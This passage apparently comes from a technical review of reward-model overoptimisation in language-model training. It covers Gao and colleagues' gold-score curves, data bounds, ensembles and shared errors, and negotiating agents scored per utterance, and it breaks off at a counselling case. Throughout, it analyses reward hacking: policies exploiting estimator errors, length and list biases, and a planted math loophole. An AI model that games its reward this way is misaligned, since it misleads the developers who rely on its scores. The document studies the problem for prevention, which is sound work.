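Light-tailed errors are not enough if the error depends on the true reward. In one of their examples, the true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The estimator is exact for replies with a true reward below −1 or above 1, but its scores for the replies in between have a random error with a standard deviation of 2. This error averages zero at every level of quality. But only the middling replies can be overrated, so they receive nearly all of the highest scores, and selecting for ever higher scores never raises the average true reward much above 1.

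Independence is also the less realistic condition, because an estimator's mistakes usually depend on what the reply says. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this dependence explains why quality fell under heavy optimisation in Gao and colleagues' experiments, which the next section describes.

The evidence on whether reward model scores are heavy-tailed is mixed. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models would overrate. Using the best one for 1% of replies would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average score by only about 0.02. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, later trained a policy to attack a newer reward model with raw token sequences. Under a KL penalty,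 the scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution has. The target model's score kept rising, while a second reward model's score rose and then fell.

Limiting the reward to a fixed range rules out heavy tails. The sentiment and question rewards in the 2019 study already had limits, though the word count did not. But a limit can hide real differences, as it would for a trading agent whose largest gains and losses matter most.

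The other option is a penalty that reacts more strongly to rare replies. The Rényi divergence of order 2 squares the policy's probabilities before comparing them with the prior's:

$$D_2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \ln \sum_a \frac{\pi(a)^2}{\pi_0(a)}$$

For the heavy-tailed policies in the table, the Rényi divergence is 11.5 and 18.4 nats instead of 0.15 and 0.0003, so the penalty grows as the exploit becomes more extreme. Laidlaw and colleagues had already found that the closely related χ² divergence often prevents reward hacking better than KL. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their attack with Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4, both reward models' scores rose together and levelled off. The second reward model stood in for the true reward, and no people rated the replies.

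## How far a learned reward can be pushed before quality falls

Finding the point at which further training lowers quality requires judging a policy's replies at many stages of many training runs. In 2022, Gao and colleagues used a reward model for this instead of human raters. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and had learned from human preferences, and they treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of replies, optimised a policy against one of these at a time, and used the gold model to check whether the replies were improving.

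The policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 already trained to imitate human-written answers. It was prompted with many kinds of instructions, and each reply was a complete episode. The estimators had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and 90,000 of them were used for training.

The gold model is an imperfect record of what people want, so in this setup a policy that exploits the gold model's mistakes appears to be improving.

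### The rise and fall of the gold score

Gao and colleagues optimised against the estimator using reinforcement learning and best-of-*n* sampling. Best-of-*n* sampling needs no training. It draws *n* replies from the policy and keeps the one the estimator scores highest. Its KL divergence from the original policy is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 5.9 nats for 1,000 replies and 10 nats for 60,000.

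One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten replies to choose from, a small estimator picked "A sponge", scoring it 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. With a hundred, it picked a description of a tornado, with an estimated score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for a single prompt jump about, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the average gold score was close to

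$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Both start at zero, which is the original policy's average. The constants α and β depend on the estimator and differ between the two methods. A larger α makes the early gain faster, and a larger β makes the decline earlier and steeper.

Gao and colleagues chose their formula for the best-of-*n* curve using results with up to 1,000 replies, and it then predicted the results with up to 60,000. Their formula for reinforcement learning is less satisfactory near the start, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

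The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where its slope is zero:

$$\alpha - \beta \ln d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.4. The peak is then at *d* = 4.5, or about 20 nats, with a gold score of 1.8. By 148 nats the policy has returned to its starting quality, although the estimator's score may have risen throughout. If β were 0.3 instead, the peak would come at 106 nats. Because a small change in β can move the peak this far, a developer can't safely reuse a stopping point from someone else's curve.

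Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to replies unlike any the estimator learned from, since simple random error cannot make quality fall. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the estimator may keep rewarding length well after extra length stops helping.

### What changes the curve

Larger estimators had a smaller β, so quality peaked later and higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, but estimators trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. Making four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons brought no improvement, while training on four times as many comparisons did.

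A policy with 6 billion parameters started better than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training. Its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between the estimator's score and the gold score was about the same for both policies. Gao and colleagues tried only these two policy sizes, so their results are weak evidence about much larger models.

In Gao and colleagues' runs, a policy trained with a KL penalty reached a higher estimator score at a given divergence, but not a higher gold score. It followed the same gold curve as an unpenalised policy and stopped sooner, so the penalty had no more benefit than ending training early. This is surprising but plausible, because the penalty contains no information about which unusual replies are good. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend on their training settings.

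A penalty can also be too weak to stop the policy from exploiting the reward. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) planted a loophole in a mathematics task and trained with a penalty coefficient of 0.001. The true reward reached 0.505 and then fell to zero within two passes through the data.

Divergence in nats also isn't comparable across methods, because reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-*n* for the same gain. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the highest expected reward possible at each divergence and finds that best-of-*n* comes close to it throughout. Much of the divergence in reinforcement learning therefore probably comes from changes to the policy that don't affect the score.

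Later experiments have found the same rise and fall with other kinds of reward. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train the policy directly on human comparisons, without a separate estimator. They used GPT-4's judgments as the gold score, and Gao's reinforcement-learning formula fitted those scores too. When they let the policy move far from its starting point, it often performed best after training on a quarter of the data.

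*Rubric Dropout* (2026) covers training on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

### How much improvement the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simplified model. In it, every possible reply has a true reward drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each reply suits a given prompt with probability *p*. The developers have *M* comparisons between replies, and the trained policy may diverge from the original by at most *K* nats on average. The original policy picks among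 suitable replies without any knowledge of their rewards. The expected gain Δ over that policy is then at most

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The limit from *K* comes from a general inequality. For any quantity *f* and any two distributions *P* and *Q*,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[f] \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) + \ln \mathbb{E}_Q[e^{f}]$$

Let *Q* describe the original policy and *P* the trained one, and let *f* be *t*(*R* − μ), where *R* is the reward of the chosen reply and *t* is any positive number. Under the original policy *R* is an ordinary draw from the normal distribution, so the last term is *t*²σ²/2. This gives

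$$t\Delta \le K + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

Dividing by *t* and choosing the best value, *t* = √(2*K*)/σ, leaves Δ ≤ σ√(2*K*).

The limit from *M* comes from counting replies. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* replies, of which about 2*pM* suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other reply, so choosing a reply outside the data gains nothing on average. At best, the policy picks the best of the 2*pM* suitable replies in the data, and the largest of *N* normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 ln *N*) on average. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the option of choosing a reply outside the data.

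With *p* at 0.01, the limits are as follows.

| Comparisons | Largest possible gain | Divergence at which the data become the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 2.9σ | 4.1 nats |
| 30,000 | 3.6σ | 6.4 nats |
| 300,000 | 4.2σ | 8.7 nats |
| 3,000,000 | 4.7σ | 11.0 nats |

Collecting ten times as many comparisons justifies only about 2.3 more nats of divergence. The 20-nat peak in the earlier example is well above all of these values but consistent with them, because much of the divergence in reinforcement learning comes from changes that don't increase the reward.

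The bound levels off where Gao's curves fall. To show that a policy can come close to the bound, Aouad and colleagues used an ideal estimator, whose score for each reply equals the expected true reward given the data. Optimising a policy further against this score never lowers its quality on average. Average quality can therefore fall only if the estimator makes worse use of its data, for instance by overrating replies unlike those it has seen.

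Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of training data, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and estimators of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the estimators on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then had each one choose among up to 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts. For each number of comparisons, *M*, they took the highest average gold score at any number of replies. When the labels contained no errors, a curve proportional to √(ln *M*) plus a constant explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks (R-squared). When a third of the labels had random errors, it explained about 95% to 96%.

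These fits are good evidence that the benefit of more data grows very slowly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. Plain ln *M* fit almost as well for the smallest estimator with clean labels (99.0% against 99.2%), and slightly better with noisy labels. Each fit also used only ten data points to set two constants. The fits test the shape of the curve but not the caps in the table, which depend on a value of *p* that nobody has measured. The experiments used best-of-*n* and a reweighting of sampled replies, so they don't show what happens when reinforcement learning changes the policy itself.

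### From one reply to a whole session

In a conversation, divergence accumulates. The probability of a session is the product of the probabilities of all the policy's replies and all the user's messages. Given the same conversation so far, the user reacts in the same way whichever policy is running. When the probability under the trained policy is divided by the probability under the reference policy, the user's part therefore cancels. Taking logarithms turns the remaining product into a sum, and averaging over the trained policy's sessions gives the chain rule:

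$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{session}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

Training programs already compute the same sum within a single reply. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes computing the KL penalty at each token but applying the reward only at the end.

A policy that diverges from the reference policy by 2 nats per turn has diverged by 20 nats after ten turns. A typical reply is then about 7 times as likely under the trained policy as under the reference policy, and a typical ten-turn session is about 485 million times as likely. Someone who monitors only the per-turn figure may think the policy has hardly changed.

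Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues both scored single replies, so applying their results to sessions is an inference that neither group tested. How strict the limit is depends on whether people compared whole sessions or individual replies. For whole sessions, 300,000 comparisons at *p* = 0.01 would support 8.7 nats per session, and a policy moving 2 nats per turn would exceed that in its fifth turn. For individual replies, if the estimator were equally reliable at every turn, each turn would have its own limit of 8.7 nats, and the same policy would stay well within it.

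The estimator is unlikely to be as reliable late in a conversation as it is early on. By the tenth turn, the history includes nine replies from the changed policy and has moved by 18 nats, so the estimator has to score the tenth reply in a conversation that the reference policy would almost never have produced. The estimator can also repeat the same mistake at every turn, in which case the errors add up instead of averaging out.

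### Combining several estimators

If estimators make different mistakes, a reply that one overrates may get a lower score from the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using a gold model of 7 billion parameters. They trained five estimators on the same comparisons, varying only the random starting values and the order of the data, and combined their scores using three rules. The table applies each rule to invented scores.

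| Reply | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Bad, overrated by one estimator | 8, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.4 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Bad, overrated by all | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4 | 4.0 |

The reply that one estimator overrates still scores highest under the mean, but not under the two cautious rules. No rule helps when all five estimators overrate the same reply.

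With best-of-*n* and clean labels, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single estimator. The improvement was up to about 75% when Coste and colleagues mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between people. The gold score did not decline under the cautious rules at up to 12,500 replies, but it did decline under the mean when labels were noisy. Going from four estimators to five made little difference.

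Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the decline but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). A single estimator needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered quality considerably. The ensemble therefore let the policy move further before quality fell, which the penalty alone had not done in Gao and colleagues' runs. A full ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, but *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports similar gold scores from one model with three scoring outputs.

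The variance rule can overreact. In the table it scores the second reply at −1.5, lower than any of the five estimators did. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula for *J* estimators:

$$\tilde r = -\beta \ln\Big(\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{-r_j/\beta}\Big)$$

The formula gives the mean when β is very large and the lowest score when β is near zero. If the scores are normally distributed, it gives the mean minus variance/(2β). At β = 1, the exact formula scores the overrated reply at 1.2, which is low enough to reject it and still within the range of the five scores. Hahami and colleagues, who ran no training experiments, still recommend the variance version for small ensembles, even though they calculate that a variance estimated from five members has a typical error of 71%.

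### Errors that every estimator shares

Results with human preference data are less encouraging. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained a language model five times with different random seeds and turned each copy into five reward estimators. All 25 estimators were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they gave different scores to replies that a policy had optimised. These differences were larger between estimators from different pretraining runs.

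Taking the lowest score means little if one estimator's 2 corresponds to another's 5, so they first had to give the estimators a common zero. They did this by adding a training term that pulled the scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

One test on summarising Reddit posts used best-of-*n* to choose summaries, which a larger estimator then compared with the original policy's. Summaries chosen by a single estimator won 85.3% of comparisons, those chosen by an ensemble with shared pretraining won 87.3%, and those chosen by an ensemble with separate pretraining won 90%. The larger estimator was trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones, so it may share some of their mistakes. Evaluation with a judge model that was not trained on those data showed more overoptimisation after reinforcement learning.

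Even when the reward models in an ensemble were pretrained separately, they shared faults. About 8% of the assistant replies in the preference data were lists, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's replies were. Summaries doubled in length when the policy was rewarded for quality, and became shorter and lost their numbers when it was rewarded for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that far from the training data, all the reward models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right.

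Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much shared error costs. If *J* estimators have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the error variance as much as averaging this many independent ones:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

In their measurements, four estimators were worth about 1.5 independent ones. That implies a correlation of about 0.56 between the estimators' errors, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of estimators would be worth only 1.8 independent ones. The estimators may be worth more than these figures suggest, because their errors were measured against another learned model, and any noise in that model looks like an error all the estimators share.

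On a small mathematics test, using five estimators instead of one to choose among 32 answers gave 2.8 percentage points more correct answers. No weighting scheme did detectably better than the plain mean, but only 3% of the model's answers were correct, so the test had little power to detect differences between the schemes.

Afrin and Shihab also proved that the estimators' scores alone cannot reveal an error they all share. If every estimator overrates lists by the same amount, their scores look the same as they would if lists were better. Finding the error requires outside evidence, such as a new round of human ratings on the current policy's replies.

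Developers can use those ratings to retrain the estimator. Gao and colleagues calculated the expected benefit, assuming that α and β stay the same in each round and the distances *d* add up. Splitting the same total distance into *k* rounds, with a new estimator for each, would add β*d* ln *k* to the gold score. In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.4, stopping at *d* = 4.5 gives a gold score of 1.8 with one estimator, 3.0 with two rounds and 4.3 with four. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds about 1.2, so each extra round adds less than the one before. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation, but with diminishing gains. Gao and colleagues expect their formula to fail once the rounds become very short, and they left testing it to later work.

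## Negotiating agents scored utterance by utterance

An opening offer in a negotiation may look no better than any other until the other side answers, so an estimator that scores single replies has little evidence to use. In *SOTOPIA-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) had a language model read finished conversations and judge how much each utterance had mattered. They then trained an estimator to predict those judgments without knowing how the conversation ends. They claim that their agent's gains involve no reward hacking, and they report enough data to test the claim.

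### Role-play with private goals

The agents practise in a role-play environment that *SOTOPIA* (2023) introduced, with 40 characters and 90 scenarios. Two language models each play a character, and neither knows the other's goal. In one scenario, Naomi tries to persuade Sophia to share the only blanket on a cold camping night. Afterwards a judge model, here GPT-4o, rates each character on seven scales. The main one is goal completion (0 to 10), and others cover the relationship (−5 to 5), knowledge gained (0 to 10) and secrets given away (−10 to 0).

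Most of the results below come from the hard set, which has 14 scenarios with ten pairs of characters each, for a total of 140 conversations per model. The policy started as a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate conversations between two copies of GPT-4o. This starting model had a goal score of 6.76 when playing against a partner trained the same way.

### Dividing a final score among the utterances

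GPT-4o receives the whole conversation and one character's goal, and rates the importance of each of that character's utterances from 0 (no effect) to 3 (a significant effect). Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this is the utterance's share *A*<sub>t</sub>. The reward is the share times the final goal score *G*:

$$r_t = G \cdot A_t$$

Suppose a seller wants at least $170 for a bicycle. She greets the buyer, asks what he needs it for, offers it at $180 with a lock included, and arranges the pickup. The buyer accepts, and the judge gives her a goal score of 9. The table shows her rewards under this rule and under three others that Yu and colleagues tried. It also shows the goal score each rule produced on the hard set.

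| Seller's utterance | Importance | Same score for all | One utterance gets everything | Shares add up to 9 | Independent shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Question about use | 1 | 9 | 0 | 2.25 | 3 |
| Offer with the lock | 3 | 9 | 9 | 6.75 | 9 |
| Pickup time | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Goal score after training** | | **5.61** | **6.64** | **6.74** | **7.21** |

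If the buyer had walked away and the judge had given her a 3, the same offer would have earned at most 3.

These labels exist only once a conversation is over, so they can't reward a policy while it is talking. Yu and colleagues therefore trained an estimator to predict the label from the conversation up to and including the utterance. Training minimises the squared error, and the best prediction under squared error is the average:

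$$R(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}[\,r_t \mid s_t, a_t\,]$$

If two thirds of such offers led to a sale and received a reward of 9, and the rest received 3, the estimator should give the next such offer 7. This score forecasts the reward that would be assigned in hindsight.

The policy then trains with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that uses the average score of a group of replies as its baseline. At each point in a conversation, the program draws 16 replies, scores them with the estimator, and makes those above the average more likely. Each reply is its own episode and scores are not added up over a session, so the policy can't collect more reward by prolonging the conversation, as the looping booking agent did.

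### A score for every utterance is not enough

Rewarding every utterance with the final score left the agent 1.15 points worse than imitation alone. Giving each utterance its own independent share of the score left it 0.45 points better, even though both methods provide the same number of rewards.

With unlimited data, the identical scores should have worked, because an estimator trained on them predicts the expected final score after a given reply, a sensible quantity to maximise. But a single final score is as noisy a guide to one utterance here as it was in the Cambridge calls, and the training conversations covered only 100 scenarios. All 16 candidate replies share the same scenario and history, so much of the estimated difference between them is probably error. GPT-4o removes some of the noise by judging which utterances mattered.

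Another, simpler reason may be that shorter conversations earned more per utterance. According to the paper's appendix, this rule divides the final score equally among the utterances instead of giving each the full amount.

When Yu and colleagues used the estimator trained on identical scores only lightly, for best-of-*n* sampling from the imitation model, the goal score was 6.79, about the same as imitation alone. The estimator hurt performance only when a policy was trained against it, which fits the pattern of overoptimisation in the previous section.

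Another comparison varied only how much of the conversation GPT-4o was given when it rated each utterance. When GPT-4o had only the preceding conversation, the agent trained on its ratings scored 6.69, no better than imitation. When GPT-4o also had the ending, the agent scored 7.81. Both versions used the relationship and knowledge scores described below and the same number of rewards, so the gain must have come from the information in the rewards.

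A judge can also get that information without knowing how the conversation will end. In *SocialRL*, a judge model does this by writing and applying two to four pass-or-fail criteria for each of six qualities at every turn. An agent trained with these scores and a reward for the outcome reached its goal in 63.3% of conversations with GPT-5.5, compared with 53.2% when trained with the outcome reward alone and 52.5% before this training. The training method also passed later rewards back to earlier turns, which Yu's doesn't, so it relied less on the turn scores alone.

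### Adding relationship and knowledge scores

An utterance can help without advancing the goal directly, for instance by putting the other person at ease. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o attribute the relationship and knowledge ratings in the same way, rescaled all three kinds of score to run from 0 to 1, and averaged them. After training on this average, the agent had a goal score of 7.81, up from 7.21.

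The rescaling may undo part of the design, because the formula as written uses the lowest and highest scores within a single conversation. The size of the final score then cancels out, and the best utterance in a failed negotiation earns as much as the best one in a successful negotiation. If the program took the lowest and highest scores from the whole dataset instead, the difference between success and failure would remain.

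Some of the 0.60-point gain may be luck. When the goal score counted double in the average, the result was 7.05, lower than with the goal score alone (7.21) or with equal weights (7.81). It's hard to see why a reward between those two should do worse than both. Differences between training runs would explain it, but the paper gives only one figure per setting. Its significance tests account for variation between test conversations but not between training runs.

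Adding believability as a fourth score lowered the result to 6.30, below the result from imitation. Training on the relationship score alone gave 7.24, as good as training on the goal itself.

The combined reward also had side effects. Across all 90 scenarios, the rating for keeping secrets fell from −0.09 for the imitation model to −0.61, although none of the rewards had this effect when used alone. Utterances grew from 37 words to 77, and conversations from 14 turns to 20. Yu and colleagues take the added length as a sign that the agent had not collapsed into short, templated replies, but it could equally mean that the estimator or the judge gives long replies higher scores. The later method in *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) also rewards utterances for progress towards a goal, but it includes a separate reward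 for avoiding repetition because agents trained without it fell into loops.

### Changing the partners and the judges

An agent's advantage should shrink with a different partner if it has learned tricks that work only on its training partner, and under a different judge if it has learned to score well with GPT-4o in particular. Yu and colleagues tried five partners and five judges. The table shows the gain in goal score over the imitation model on the hard set.

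| Model swapped in | As partner: goal reward only | As partner: three rewards | As judge: goal reward only | As judge: three rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation model | 0.45 | 0.99 | not run | not run |
| GPT-4o | 0.66 | 1.48 | 0.45 | 1.05 |
| GPT-4 | not run | not run | 0.59 | 1.49 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 1.29 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.43 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −0.08 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.86 |

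The agent trained on three rewards did better than imitation learning in every test, which is good evidence that it had not merely learned GPT-4o's quirks. The evidence that the gain holds across partners is weaker, because the gain was close to zero with Claude, and the agent trained on the goal reward alone did worse than imitation learning with two of the five partners.

Like the estimators in an ensemble, the judges may share errors, such as a bias toward long and agreeable replies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine model judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5, and finds that using different model families did not remove the shared errors. At those levels of correlation, five judges would be equivalent to between 2 and 2.7 independent ones.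 This range is only a rough guide, because neither estimate comes from role-play.

Two later groups tested the agent under other conditions. *SocialRL* retrained it following Yu's method and ran it on the hard set with newer partners and a DeepSeek judge. The retrained agent scored 6.92 against imitation's 5.17 with a small partner, 4.43 against 4.49 with a mid-sized one, and 4.34 against 5.11 with GPT-5.5. Repeated evaluations of these models typically varied by 0.3 to 0.5 points, so the mid-sized result is roughly a tie. On a larger set of 259 easier scenarios with GPT-5.5 as partner, the agent reached its goal slightly more often than imitation did (60.5% against 57.9%). These results come from a competitor's reimplementation, but they suggest that the agent's advantage on hard scenarios depends on the partner.

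Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles*, trained a model of the same size to play both characters, giving it a single reward at the end of each conversation. In their tests, it beat Yu's agent on every scale they report. However, GPT-5 supplied the training reward and a version of GPT-5 did the final judging, so the comparison favours their agent. They name reward hacking as a practical problem in this kind of training.

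### Ratings by people

Yu and colleagues also had people rate 28 conversations per model, two from each hard scenario. Two of four trained in-house annotators rated each conversation, without knowing which model was which. The comparison included the older method in *SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which trains an agent to imitate a stronger model's conversations and then the agent's own best-rated ones.

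| Training | GPT-4o's rating | People's rating | Gap | Words per utterance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sotopia-π | 6.84 | 5.41 | 1.43 | 36 |
| Goal reward only | 7.21 | 5.80 | 1.41 | 52 |
| Three rewards | 7.81 | 5.89 | 1.92 | 77 |

Adding the two extra scores raised GPT-4o's rating by 0.60 and people's by 0.09. GPT-4o rated the full method 0.97 higher than Sotopia-π, and people rated it 0.48 higher. Taken at face value, about half of GPT-4o's measured improvement over Sotopia-π also appeared in people's ratings, but almost none of the improvement from the extra scores did. A bias toward longer replies in GPT-4o's ratings would produce the same pattern, and nobody compared replies of equal length.

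But 28 conversations are too few to settle it. Wang and colleagues used the same number, and a difference of 0.74 points between two models in their study had a p-value of 0.49. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. Their tests imply a standard error of roughly 0.5 to 1 point. If Yu's ratings were about as noisy, a measured rise of 0.09 is compatible with both no improvement and the full 0.60. The rise of 0.48 over Sotopia-π could also be chance. According to the appendix, the annotators rated the imitation model too, but the paper doesn't report the result, so we don't know how people rated the gain over the starting point.

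Yu and colleagues also report that GPT-4o's ratings correlated better with people's for the full method (0.87) than for Sotopia-π (0.67). GPT-4o's ratings therefore still separated the full method's better conversations from its worse ones. But the policy could have exploited GPT-4o, because overrating every conversation by the same amount would not change the correlation.

Wang and colleagues had earlier found a widening gap between GPT-4's ratings and people's when they used GPT-4's goal ratings to select training conversations. On their 28 conversations, GPT-4 rated the untrained model 0.36 points higher than people did. The difference grew to 1.27 points after imitation and 1.42 after the final stage. It was 0.64 when GPT-4 itself played the same scenarios.

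The claim of "no reward hacking" is stronger than the evidence supports. The results with swapped judges make it unlikely that the trained agent exploits GPT-4o alone, and people did not rate the agent any lower. It would take a study several times larger to determine whether people find it better than the simpler versions.

### Valuing an utterance by simulated endings

In *SAVOIR*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object that Yu's labels credit an utterance only for its contribution to the ending that occurred, even though a good move may have made better endings possible. The estimator partly addresses this by averaging over similar conversations, but that helps little with an unusual move that appears only once in the data.

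Their method, SAVOIR, estimates an utterance's value by simulation, an approach that developers have also used for assistants. Take any subset *S* of the agent's utterances, delete the others from the conversation along with the partner's answers to them, and let two models carry on from there to the end. The value of the subset is the average score over *J* such endings:

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} U(\tau_j)$$

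The score *U* is half goal completion, 30% relationship and 20% knowledge. Feng and colleagues then divide the credit by Shapley values, a rule from cooperative game theory. Add the *n* utterances one at a time, note how much each raises the value when it joins, and average over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

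For the bicycle seller, take only the question about use and the offer with the lock. Suppose the simulations give these averages:

| Utterances kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 4 |
| Question only | 5 |
| Offer only | 6 |
| Both | 9 |

If the question joins first, it adds 1 and the offer then adds 4. If the offer joins first, it adds 2 and the question then adds 3. The question's Shapley value is therefore (1 + 3)/2 = 2, and the offer's is (4 + 2)/2 = 3. These sum to 5, the total gain from 4 to 9. The question adds only 1 alone, but its Shapley value is 2 because it also makes the offer more effective.

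Before training the estimator, Feng and colleagues rescale the values in each conversation so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 10, which doesn't preserve each utterance's share of the gain. The seller's question, which was credited with two fifths of the gain, would get 0. Even in a hopeless conversation, the least harmful utterance would get 10.

The rule also depends on the accuracy of the scores it divides. Shapley values are additive, so if the judge overrates something, the excess is divided among the utterances. The program can also make a conversation incoherent by deleting exchanges, for example when the buyer refers to a deleted offer, and the simulated endings are then doubtful.

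An exact calculation for ten utterances would require evaluating all 1,024 subsets. SAVOIR samples at most 200, favouring those that keep or drop only one or two utterances, and simulates each twice.

Averaging over subsets does not always help. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026) compared ways of crediting agents that work as a team and found that an approximation to Shapley values did worse at putting the right answer first. The approximation diluted the credit for decisive moves and rewarded steady but unremarkable contributions, such as summarizing what others had proposed.

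### Whether SAVOIR is an improvement

SAVOIR scored 7.18 on the hard set with GPT-4o as its partner. Feng and colleagues report this as a 7.5% improvement over Yu's agent, which they list at 6.68, but Yu and colleagues reported 7.17 for their agent on that test. The other comparisons have similar problems.

| Test | SAVOIR | Yu's agent, as Feng and colleagues list it | Yu's agent, in the original paper |
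|---|---|---|---|
| Hard set, GPT-4o as partner | 7.18 | 6.68 | 7.17 |
| All scenarios, GPT-4o as partner | 8.42 | 8.31 | 8.31 |
| Hard set, self-play | 7.93 | 7.81 | 7.81 |
| All scenarios, self-play | 8.43 | 7.80 | 8.57 |

Feng and colleagues say in a footnote that they reproduced the results for Yu's agent with the official code and the same computing budget. The 6.68 may come from such a rerun, which would be a fairer comparison than a published number. But two of the other entries match the original paper to the second decimal, which is unlikely for a rerun. The 7.80 is probably a copying error, because it is the original paper's figure for the imitation model. The self-play rows are also not quite comparable, because Yu's agent played those tests against the imitation model rather than itself.

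Compared with the published figures, SAVOIR is ahead by 0.01 on the test that Feng and colleagues emphasise and behind by 0.14 in self-play across all scenarios. Differences this small mean little, because Yu's paper reports both 7.17 and 7.39 for its agent, in separate tables, on what appears to be the same test.

The choice of baseline also affects the test of SAVOIR's two components. Simulated endings without Shapley values scored 6.89, and Shapley values applied to the actual ending scored 6.96. Both scores are higher than the 6.68 baseline but lower than the 7.17 baseline.

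Human ratings favour SAVOIR more clearly. Five expert annotators rated how strategic the replies were in the 14 hard scenarios, giving SAVOIR 4.06 out of 5 and Yu's agent 3.41. They also thought SAVOIR's estimator divided credit more fairly in 67% of comparisons, and preferred Yu's in 16%. The rating guidelines reserved the top score for replies that combined tactics such as anchoring, framing and timing. An agent can combine these tactics without reaching its character's goal, and the annotators did not rate whether the characters reached their goals.

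## A counselling model whose score rose while its counselling got worse

In the negotiation studies, GPT-4o wrote the training labels and also did most of the scoring afterwards. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a counselling model on a preference reward model but tested it during training on a benchmark that was not used to train it. The reward model's score kept rising, while the benchmark score rose and then fell.

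### The counsellor, its reward and the outside measure

The policy was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a language model with 35 billion parameters that the researchers had already fine-tuned to give clinically appropriate replies. It read a conversation between a counsellor and a patient and wrote the counsellor's next reply. The training data were 10,000 real conversations sampled from a private collection.

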